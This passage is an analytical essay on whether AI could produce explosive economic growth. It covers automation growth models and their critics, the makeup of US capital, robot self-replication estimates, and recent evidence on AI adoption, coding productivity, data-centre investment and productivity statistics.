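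The first scenario extends the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. This scenario has three versions, in which machines eventually do every task, all but 3% of tasks, or a share that approaches 100% without reaching it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but eventually slows to the rate of human improvement if 3% of tasks are never automated.

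In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulated economy starts in 2020 already growing at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so these dates are not forecasts for the real economy.

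The difference between the two comes down to a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Growth can explode without any increase in population only if Φ is above 1. It is roughly

Φ = (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/initial output growth

If people improve by 0.5% a year and total output initially grows by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. The dividing line is an automation rate of 1.75%, almost exactly ChatGPT's estimate for private business. That estimate is unlikely to be accurate enough to show which side of the line the economy is on.

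Whether Φ is just above or just below 1 hardly matters for this century, because an explosion with Φ just above 1 would be extremely slow. If Φ were 1.05 and growth started at 2%, income would become infinite in 1,000 years, according to the formula for a finite-time singularity. With the computer industry's Φ of 2.06 and growth of 4.2%, the same formula gives 23 years. In the full model, it takes nearly 40 years, because machines must first take over the last tasks that people do.

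In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13% by 2040 instead of nearly 10%. The paper is still preliminary, and a change of that size within two months shows that the model's dates are imprecise.

### The dispute over full automation

Critics object that both simulations extrapolate from past automation, although AI may be a different kind of technology. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) notes that a growth economist would have recognised all the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. New ideas in the model improve every machine-run task by the same proportion, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey adds that AI might make research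 more productive, while Jones and Tonetti fix the relationship between research and new ideas at a value from past data.

The objection about bottlenecks is only partly convincing. Companies have always had reasons to automate expensive tasks, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts, but the incentive should grow as the remaining tasks take up more of total costs. The omission of digital workers is a more serious gap, because a large supply of them would relieve the labour shortage that slows growth in the simulations. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and does not calculate how much they would raise growth.

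The blog Bayesian Investor predicts general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to robots, because it reads his slow simulation as implying human-level general labour only in the 2040s or later. It also notes that the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have affected them much.

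That last point is sound, and it limits what we can learn about AI from any historical study. But the forecast for robots is much weaker. It assumes that AI's rapid progress on software tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the only direct evidence for this is a few demonstrations of robot dexterity.

Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth beyond 2%, but only after machines have taken over most weak links. His slides give two examples of how long that can take. Self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but reading scans was only part of their job, and there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more.

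Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the future to combine them. Their model also produces the critics' outcome, explosive growth, once machines can do every task. They disagree with the critics about how soon machines could do tasks such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. Even Bayesian Investor expects some weak links to slow growth after 2030, but thinks most will be physical inputs such as energy rather than human labour.

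## Physical capital: what AI could improve, type by type

Most of the capital in a rich economy consists of buildings, roads and pipes. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put American fixed assets, public and private, at $94.6 trillion in September 2025. Structures accounted for $76.0 trillion, equipment for $11.2 trillion and software for only $1.5 trillion. To improve almost all forms of capital, AI would therefore have to improve houses, sewers and office blocks.

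The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, publishes a separate figure for housing. The table below compares BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets* with the Federal Reserve's total for the end of 2024. The last column shows how long BEA expects new assets to stay in service.

| Type of capital | Value | Share | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|
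| Housing | $35.0 trillion | 38% | 80 years for a house, 65 for a block of flats |
| Other structures | $38.7 trillion | 42% | 31 years for a factory, 36 for an office building, 45 for a highway |
| Equipment | $10.7 trillion | 12% | 12–27 years for most industrial machinery, 33 for power transmission equipment |
| Research and development | $5.0 trillion | 5% | Not listed |
| Software | $1.4 trillion | 2% | 3–5 years |
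| Films, books and other originals | $0.7 trillion | 1% | Not listed |

The service lives are rough estimates. BEA took the one for houses from a 1963 study and set those for software by its own judgement in 1999.

Physical capital is replaced slowly because it lasts a long time. According to BEA's *Gross private domestic investment*, Americans invested $5.44 trillion in private fixed assets in 2025. BEA's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* values the assets in place at the start of that year at $70.3 trillion, so matching them would take 13 years of investment at the 2025 pace, even if nothing wore out. BEA's *Private fixed investment in structures* shows that spending on structures fell from $2,096 billion in 2024 to $2,064 billion in 2025, while total private fixed investment rose by almost 5%. Spending on new data centres was not enough to raise the total for structures.

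These values understate the role of software, which must earn much more per dollar each year because it goes out of date so fast. BEA writes off custom software at 33% a year and a new house at 1.1%. If investors also want a 5% return, a dollar of software must bring in 38 cents a year and a dollar of housing about 6 cents. All American software then costs its owners about $560 billion a year. The Federal Reserve's *IMA Tables* (2026) put the depreciation of all fixed assets at $5.1 trillion a year, and adding the same 5% return brings their annual cost to about $9.8 trillion. Software is about 6% of that, more than three times its share of the stock. Poleg's *What American Business Capital Is Made Of* also shows that intellectual property, mostly research and software, was 15.1% of accumulated business capital in 2024 but 40.5% of new business investment.

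The table also leaves out skills, which count as capital in Hanson's sense. The US national accounts have no official measure of them, as BEA's *Valuing Human Capital as an Asset* points out. The World Bank's *Taking a comprehensive view of wealth to meet today's development challenges* (2021) ranks human capital as the largest part of global wealth. American employees were earning $15.9 trillion a year in late 2025, just over half of the value the economy added. That pay rewards effort as well as training, but it suggests that AI could directly affect the largest form of capital.

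### What AI could do for each type

AI improves skills by making them easy to copy. It doesn't make an accountant's own training more productive, and may leave it worth very little. But a person needs years to qualify as an accountant, while adding another copy of an AI accountant takes only another set of chips. If the copies worked as well as people, this kind of capital could grow as fast as factories could make chips.

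AI could increase the supply of manual skills by directing less skilled workers, though people would still have to do the physical work. An inexperienced worker with a camera and an earpiece might manage a repair that now takes a trained electrician, while the AI watches and explains each step. This would help most where plenty of workers are available but few have the necessary knowledge. It would do little for bricklaying, where physical work takes most of the time.

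AI can directly do part of the work in software and research. These make up only 7% of fixed assets, so they affect the rest mainly by providing better designs. Firms benefit from better equipment designs only as they replace their old equipment. Better control software can help sooner, because a firm can load it onto a machine it already owns, provided the machine's sensors and motors are good enough. The study of 16 countries found that equipment has been getting cheaper since 1980, while buildings have not.

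AI might cut the cost of constructing buildings by producing drawings, ordering materials and planning the crews' work. The larger savings require robots that can do physical work, such as pouring foundations, on a muddy site.

AI might do more, and sooner, by making fuller use of existing buildings. A bakery that runs one eight-hour shift leaves its building and ovens idle for 16 hours a day. Robot bakers could triple the hours of use without any construction. The same change could spread through factories, workshops and laboratories, which makes it one of the few improvements to structures that are both broad and quick. But the gain can't be repeated once buildings are in use 24 hours a day. It also does nothing for highways and power lines, which already operate around the clock.

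Housing is the type of physical capital that AI could improve least. AI might heat a house more cheaply or help the owner find a tenant, but the house will provide much the same shelter as before. Cheaper construction would help with new houses, but these add little each year to a stock that lasts for generations. However, houses don't make machines, so if they failed to improve, living standards would suffer more than industrial growth would.

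The supply of land is fixed, but AI could help farmers get more from a field, miners find more ore, and architects fit more floors on a plot where the rules allow them. Permits take both work and waiting. One AI could write an application overnight and another could check it, but the law requires some delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. During the pandemic, its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

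### A bakery with four costs

To see how these uneven improvements combine, suppose a bakery costs $1 million to set up: $400,000 for machines, $300,000 for the building, $200,000 for land and permits, and $100,000 for a power connection. It earns $100,000 a year after wear and running costs, a return of 10%.

| What changes | Cost of the project | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | 10% |
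| Machines cost half as much | $800,000 | 12.5% |
| Machines are free | $600,000 | 16.7% |
| Everything costs half as much | $500,000 | 20% |
| Everything except land and permits is free | $200,000 | 50% |
| Costs stay the same, but the bakery runs three times as long | $1,000,000 | Up to 30% |

Halving every cost would raise the baker's return to 20%. That is a bigger gain than making the machines free, but it is well short of the market return of about 32% that explosive growth requires in Hanson's model. To reach 32% through lower costs alone, the baker would have to set up for about $310,000. If land and permits still cost $200,000, the cost of everything else would have to fall by 86%, from $800,000 to about $110,000.

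Longer hours alone come close to the target. The 30% figure depends on the baker being able to sell three times as much bread at the old price, which is plausible for one bakery but not for all of them at once.

Competition would also erode the other gains. When machines fall to half price, rivals also want to open bakeries and bid for the same plots. If land and permits rise from $200,000 to $400,000, the project costs $1 million again and returns 10%. The landowner then gets the whole benefit of the cheaper machines. The more easily bakers can find other sites, the smaller this increase would be.

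Waiting is a fifth cost. Suppose the baker spends the full $1 million and then waits two years for her power connection. If she could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the delay raises the project's true cost to $1.10 million. If she could have earned 32% a year, it raises the cost to $1.74 million. In a fast-growing economy, where returns are higher, a delay that would otherwise hardly matter becomes one of the largest costs.

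### Robots that build robots

All of the bakery's costs include labour, because somebody has to build the oven, lay the cable and mix the concrete. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that replacing this labour could set off what they call an industrial explosion. Robots that could do almost all skilled physical work would end the shortage of workers that limits growth today. They could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build power plants and chip factories to supply the AI that controls the robots.

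They expect this to begin gradually, with AI designing robots and managing the people who build them. General-purpose robots would come next, probably humanoid ones at first, because most equipment is built for the human body. In time it would be cheaper to redesign the equipment around specialised machines.

They name control and cost as the main barriers. In 2025 they judged general-purpose robots in unfamiliar settings to be about as dexterous as a very drunk person. Surgical robots can be far more delicate. A manufacturer's paid advertisement claims that one of its robots, controlled by a person, peeled a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. If the claim is right, the hardware can already do fine work, but there is no AI yet that can direct it in an unfamiliar kitchen or on a building site.

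On cost, they start from a price of about $100,000 for the best humanoid robots and a rough guess that the world makes 10,000 a year. They then apply the trend for solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number produced. A 100,000-fold increase in the total number of robots ever made would be about 16.6 doublings, enough to cut the price by 97.5%, to around $2,500. Output would then be a billion robots a year. However, robots have joints and gearboxes, which solar panels lack, and nobody knows whether their price would follow the same trend that far.

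They offer three ways to estimate how fast such an economy might double:

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to build factories | About 2.5 years | Automated factories can double their number in two years, and three-quarters of them work on making more |
| Time a robot takes to pay for itself | About six months | A $100,000 robot does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year |
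| Growth of living things | Days or weeks | Machines copy themselves as fast as fruit flies |

The factory estimate implies growth of 32% a year, just above the usual threshold for explosive growth, so small changes in its assumptions would bring it below. Growth would be 21% if factories took three years to build instead of two, and 22% if only half of all factories were used to build more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed two years because power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting the time needed for permits. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months.

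A bigger problem with using construction times is that they don't measure how long a factory takes to produce enough to pay for another. A $1 billion factory might take a year to build, but if it earns $200 million a year, its owners need five years of earnings to buy a second.

As a crude check from the national accounts, the US economy was producing $30.8 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, with fixed assets worth $94.6 trillion. If Americans had invested three-quarters of that output, including what was needed to replace worn-out assets, the stock would have grown by 19% a year and doubled in about four years. A robot economy could grow faster than this because it wouldn't need to copy the houses. But it would have to build the robots, and it would run short of other things sooner if technology stood still.

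The payback estimate assumes that a robot works about five times as many hours as a person and so earns $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, computing, maintenance and wear, the return is over 200%. The first robots may earn that much, but the price of their work falls as they multiply. If competition among robots cut the price of a year's human labour from $50,000 to $10,000, each robot would earn $25,000 a year after expenses, a return of 25%. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the market would eventually saturate, but they expect outside investment to pay for many more robots than the early ones' earnings could.

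The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues similarly that one more labourer adds very little in Qatar, which can draw on an almost unlimited supply of migrants. The comparison with robots is weaker than it looks, because labourers in Qatar are plentiful relative to everything else, whereas robots could also build the machines and buildings they work with. How much another robot adds depends mainly on whether the supply of everything else keeps up.

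Living things matter to the argument only as proof that fast replication is physically possible. In ideal conditions, fruit flies, which have brains, muscles and digestive systems, can double their total mass in under a week, and duckweed can do so in under two days. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't predict that industry will match these rates. Flies also find their raw materials ready to eat, whereas the materials for robots must be extracted from ore.

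### Energy and materials

Sunlight could support a lot of industrial growth. Humanity's energy production is roughly 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would be enough to multiply energy use by a hundred.

Copper is a tighter limit. At 5.5 tons per megawatt of solar capacity, they estimate that the hundredfold increase would need about 20 billion tons. Known reserves, other discovered deposits and estimated undiscovered deposits total 6.6 billion tons. That would be enough for a 33-fold increase, or about five doublings, which would take more than twelve years if energy use doubled every two and a half years.

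Ordinary rock contains far more copper. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, about 0.015% of the copper in the continental crust would meet the need. (They write 15%, apparently by mistake.) But average rock is only 0.006% copper, so producing one ton of the metal would require processing about 17,000 tons of rock, even if every gram were recovered. This could use up much of the new energy. Better designs might need less copper, or none. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have hardly ever exhausted a valuable mineral.

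Resources that depend on living systems have done worse. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* finds that renewable natural capital, such as forests and fisheries, has fallen dramatically per person worldwide, although total wealth per person rose by 21% between 1995 and 2020. Gains from building and learning more than offset the loss. It is much less certain that this substitution could continue through a hundredfold expansion.

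### Where investment can remove a bottleneck

High returns draw money to whatever is scarce. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, recalls that when the American shale boom began, some people claimed it would be held back by a lack of equipment such as frac pumps, which force fluid into rock to release oil. But the United States has been the world's largest producer of crude oil since 2018. Arora reports similar concerns in 2026 about the factories and equipment needed for semiconductors and electric power.

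The shale precedent is good evidence that investment can relieve any shortage of things that people know how to make. If chip plants, memory chips, transformers or turbines limit growth, their prices rise and investors build more. But a boom in one industry doesn't show that every supplier could expand at once. In the shale boom, pump makers could hire workers and buy steel from the rest of the economy. In an economy-wide boom, all suppliers would be bidding for the same steel, and for the same workers until robots could replace them.

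Investment also takes time to become useful, and the delay can slow growth considerably. Suppose an economy's investment adds 35% to its capital each year. If the new capital is ready the following year, the economy grows at 35%. If it takes two years longer, growth settles at 23%, because the capital arriving today comes from investment made when the economy was much smaller. With five extra years, growth settles at 16%. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, report that delays of a few years only slightly reduce growth in their model, and so don't overturn its conclusion. More money can shorten the delay when the problem is a shortage of crews or parts, but not when concrete has to cure or an inspector has to wait for a hearing.

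MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow permit approval would become extremely costly, and that any country willing to waive permits would soon account for most of the world's industry. Erdil and Besiroglu also think that holding back AI through regulation would probably require lasting worldwide coordination. If a country with a tenth of the world's industry grew at 32% a year while the rest grew at 3%, it would overtake the rest combined in about nine years. A country starting with a hundredth would need nearly 19. Either country would also need others to keep selling it ore, chips and machine tools. Permits are therefore less likely to limit growth worldwide permanently, but they could still slow the world economy for a decade or two.

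Investment can't create more land, and this could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this kind of objection seldom calculate how much growth it would prevent. We can estimate this with the production function from the growth models, assuming natural inputs stay fixed while all other inputs grow a hundredfold. tralac's *World Bank report finds rise in global wealth but inequality persists* puts natural capital, such as forests and fisheries, at 3% of total wealth in the rich countries of the OECD. If fixed inputs have a weight of 3% in production, output per unit of everything else falls by only 13%. If their weight is 20%, the same as the share of land and permits in the bakery's costs, it falls by 60%. Both figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, and a lower elasticity would make the losses larger. Land limits a bakery more than a solar farm or a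 factory, because a bakery has to be near its customers, while a solar farm can go in a desert and a factory can add floors.

Demand may limit growth before land does. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of a pizzeria that becomes more productive as it grows, until people have had enough pizza and start buying hamburgers. Knowing how to make better pizza may not help anyone make better hamburgers. The essay argues that if owners reinvested all their income in more capital, they would end up with capital nobody uses, like China's ghost cities. Even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. The essay still predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically for a time, but argues that growth is unlikely to stay at 30% a year.

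A baker facing a glut of bread will have little reason to build a second bakery, however cheap robots, ovens and power become, until someone invents things that people want more than another loaf.

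## Current AI: tests, use, investment and productivity

Robot bakers and self-replicating factories don't exist yet, so most of the evidence on current AI comes from work at a computer. The gains from AI are large in single tasks, smaller in finished products, and hard to find in national statistics.

### Tests that span occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI on professional work from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Among the occupations in each sector with at least 60% digital tasks, they chose about five with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The average task takes an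 expert seven hours.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human expert's. They were not told which was which, although a model's writing style sometimes revealed it. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so this score understates what AI can do now.

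AI could take over a smaller share of the work than its score of nearly half, because someone has to check which drafts are good. If checking a draft takes an hour and the expert redoes every draft that fails, a seven-hour task would take her 4.7 hours on average, a saving of a third. But the median GDPval task takes 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), and on a task of that length she would save only 5%.

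GDPval leaves out all manual work, as well as work that depends on confidential records, a company's own software, unwritten know-how or talking to people. Every request includes the background that the task needs, whereas people in actual jobs spend much of their effort working out what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this background, the AI did worse.

Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, the weak-link formula implies that AI with infinite productivity at everything these workers do would make the economy 11% richer if the displaced workers stayed idle and 23% richer if they all moved to other work. This one-off gain equals about five to ten years of ordinary growth. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, but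 its published results still use only the original tasks.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure how far AI can automate remote work, which excludes any work that must be done on site. High scores on either test would show that AI can do many kinds of desk work, but not whether it can help anyone lay bricks, bake bread or repair a sewer.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

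The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% had adopted it by the end of 2025. The share reached about 22% in July 2026. Gowder, who summarised Allen's note, adds that over 20% of firms had expected to use AI in the first half of the year, so the rise was roughly what they had planned.

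Other surveys find much wider use. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. Wells's *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026) cites an August 2025 survey in which 55% of people in the United States said they used AI.

Part of the difference comes from how surveys count firms. Large firms are more likely to use AI, but most firms are small, and a simple count gives every firm the same weight. Imagine 90 bakeries with five workers each and ten bread factories with 500 each. If all the factories and 12 of the bakeries use AI, only 22% of firms use it, but those firms employ 93% of the workers.

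A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI runs the whole accounts department. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes adoption among US firms as widespread but shallow. The executives surveyed for that paper believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains, and they expected larger gains in future, especially in finance and high-skill services.

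Those gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, which makes them harder to add up across the economy. For example, a bakery that uses AI to write better advertisements may take customers from its rivals without increasing the total amount of bread baked.

Data on what people do with AI show a similarly narrow pattern. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) cites an analysis of conversations with Claude, which found that people used it mostly for software development, technical writing and analysis. Claude's users may not be typical of AI users, but in the Census survey, adoption is also highest in the information sector and in professional and technical services, which employ many programmers.

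### From more code to finished software

AI's effect on output should appear first in programming, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record every step of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, submits changes for review as a pull request and publishes a finished version as a release.

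Demirer and colleagues measured how much each of these increased after developers adopted three kinds of AI: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents that work alone and return the result.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
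| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

(The totals use unrounded figures.)

The best-known results, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, come from the last column. Each adds the effect on developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effect on different developers who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group achieved either increase. The releases total includes nothing for autonomous agents, because they cannot publish releases themselves. If those agents are left out of the commits total too, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, so most of the gain in commits still does not carry through to releases.

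Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They did not use developers from the same year because many of them may have used AI without leaving a public trace. But anything else that changed between the two years can affect the result.

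As a check, they applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software so it runs the same way on different machines. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for those who adopted supervised agents. Some of the measured effect may therefore reflect the kind of people who try new tools, but probably not most of it.

The release figures are less certain than the commit figures. They cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, and they differ greatly between products. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's or OpenAI's agents. The products may differ in quality, or they may attract different kinds of developers.

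To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete results. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and the best-fitting elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. With that value, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by less than 10%. The model predicts an increase almost as large from the 228% more code that developers actually wrote with autocomplete.

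The estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for tasks across the whole economy. It supports their choice only weakly, because it comes from six data points on one early tool. The model also assumes that developers don't spend any of the time they save on later stages, such as reviewing code. Agents raised output at the middle stages by more than the model predicted, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. As AI takes over more of the process, the bottleneck moves closer to the final product.

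### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Before the spring of 2025, developers added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's store. By April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. Google's store recovered modestly from a long decline, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level.

Use of new apps did not keep up with their number. In each store, the total number of ratings or downloads that a month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time to try them. In the second case, app developers have the same problem as the baker with too much bread.

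Demirer and colleagues conclude that these figures rule out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited consumers, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that gets at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some people may also have switched to an app that suits them better without spending more time on apps overall.

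App store data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, such as a program that schedules a bakery chain's ovens. The data cover barely a year of programming with agents, which may be too short for good new apps to gain users.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

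That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, such as the pressure to meet the target. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using it. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rose by 60% after she adopted AI, while output among those colleagues rose by 10%, the estimate would be that AI multiplied her output by 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46.

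The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and the higher estimate could easily be due to chance. He and colleagues think that both methods understate a gain that grows with experience. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI but had roughly doubled after nine months. However, developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, so heavy use may partly result from high output.

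The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so the average reviewer had twice as many to handle.

The company responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but problems that make code harder to maintain could take years to appear.

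Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold.

AI helped much more with new code than with old. Adoption raised output by 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022. The increase was 12% in older collections, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. Software is a form of capital, and AI mostly improved additions to the stock, with much less effect on existing software. If the same is true of other kinds of capital, AI's benefits will spread slowly, because most houses, roads and machines are already in place.

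He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, had many new projects and made output a public target. They also count pull requests, which can be worth a lot or nothing.

The measured effect is much smaller across programmers in general. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analysed more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, using a program trained to recognise AI-written code. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions (small blocks of code) that US developers produce, but that this has raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6%. The data files date from January 2026, so they can't reflect the agents that developers adopted later that year.

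### The boom in data centres

National statistics show spending on AI much more clearly than its results. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, report a sharp rise in investment in data centres and in the chips and other equipment inside them. Companies are building to meet expected as well as existing demand.

Nobody has an exact total for this investment. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) explains that the US national accounts have no line for AI. Large technology companies' reported capital spending includes projects unrelated to AI, as Soto and colleagues point out, but leaves out some of the data centres the companies rent.

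Soto and colleagues roughly estimated AI-related investment by combining spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers. This investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, but imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters. If a company spends $10 million on a data centre, including $7 million on imported servers, the project directly adds only $3 million to US GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces how AI enters the national accounts and also emphasises the crucial role of data centres.

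The boom has already made memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres more expensive, according to Carollo and colleagues. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. Together these increases raised overall inflation. AI processors have continued to get cheaper relative to their computing power, but Soto and colleagues describe memory as an increasingly tight constraint, which makes it a weak link among AI's own inputs.

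None of this is evidence that AI improves capital broadly. High investment in data centres shows that investors expect good returns from them. Hanson's condition concerns the return on the worst project that investors still fund, and that return may not have changed. Even building a trillion dollars' worth of American data centres in one year would add only about 1% to the country's fixed assets. The other assets would become more productive only if AI were put to use in them.

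If AI had already improved most kinds of capital, new capital goods should generally be getting cheaper. Instead, the AI investment boom has made some of them more expensive for other buyers, such as a baker who needs a new till, because data centres are buying up the memory chips that these goods also use.

A boom in one kind of capital could still raise the return on the worst project that gets funded, if it absorbed so much saving that investors stopped funding ordinary projects. That had not happened by 2025, when investment in private structures fell only slightly. Data centres made up some of that investment, but they can't account for most of it, because the total also includes houses, shops and offices.

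### What the productivity figures show

US output per hour grew about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. But it casts doubt on new technology as the cause, because the pattern across industries doesn't fit that explanation well. Carollo and colleagues also think that most of the increase in growth has causes older than the spread of generative AI. They find only small effects of AI on productivity so far.

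The blogger aleximas disagrees, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that a large upward revision to the official data showed signs of gains from AI. Highfill and Samuels also link AI to higher productivity in their baseline model, but they infer its effect indirectly and discuss an alternative model.

If AI had caused the faster growth, growth should have sped up most in the firms or industries that use AI more. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a Goldman Sachs economist had found no meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption across the economy. But companies reported a median productivity gain of about 30% in two specific uses.

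Soto and colleagues compared industries by how much of their work AI might affect. Productivity appears to have grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information. But the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time, so AI probably did not cause the faster growth.

We should expect small effects from AI at this stage, whether its reach turns out to be narrow or broad. If the firms that produce half of US output used AI for a tenth of their work, and it made that work 30% more productive, output would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that gain would add half a percentage point a year to growth, which would be hard to separate from everything else that affects productivity.

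If all firms used the same AI for half of their work, the gain would be ten times as large, about 15% before any bottlenecks. Today's small gain could therefore come from a technology that will never spread beyond a few desk jobs or from one that has only begun to spread.

Statistics may also miss some early gains. When a baker's staff spend a month learning a new system, statisticians count their wages as a cost but usually don't count what they learn as investment, so measured productivity falls at first. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If AI lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns at half the price, her revenue stays the same, and the statistics may show no increase in output.

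Measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies also arrived years after the investment. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) describes AI as plausibly the newest such technology. Carollo and colleagues think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they call the size and timing very uncertain.

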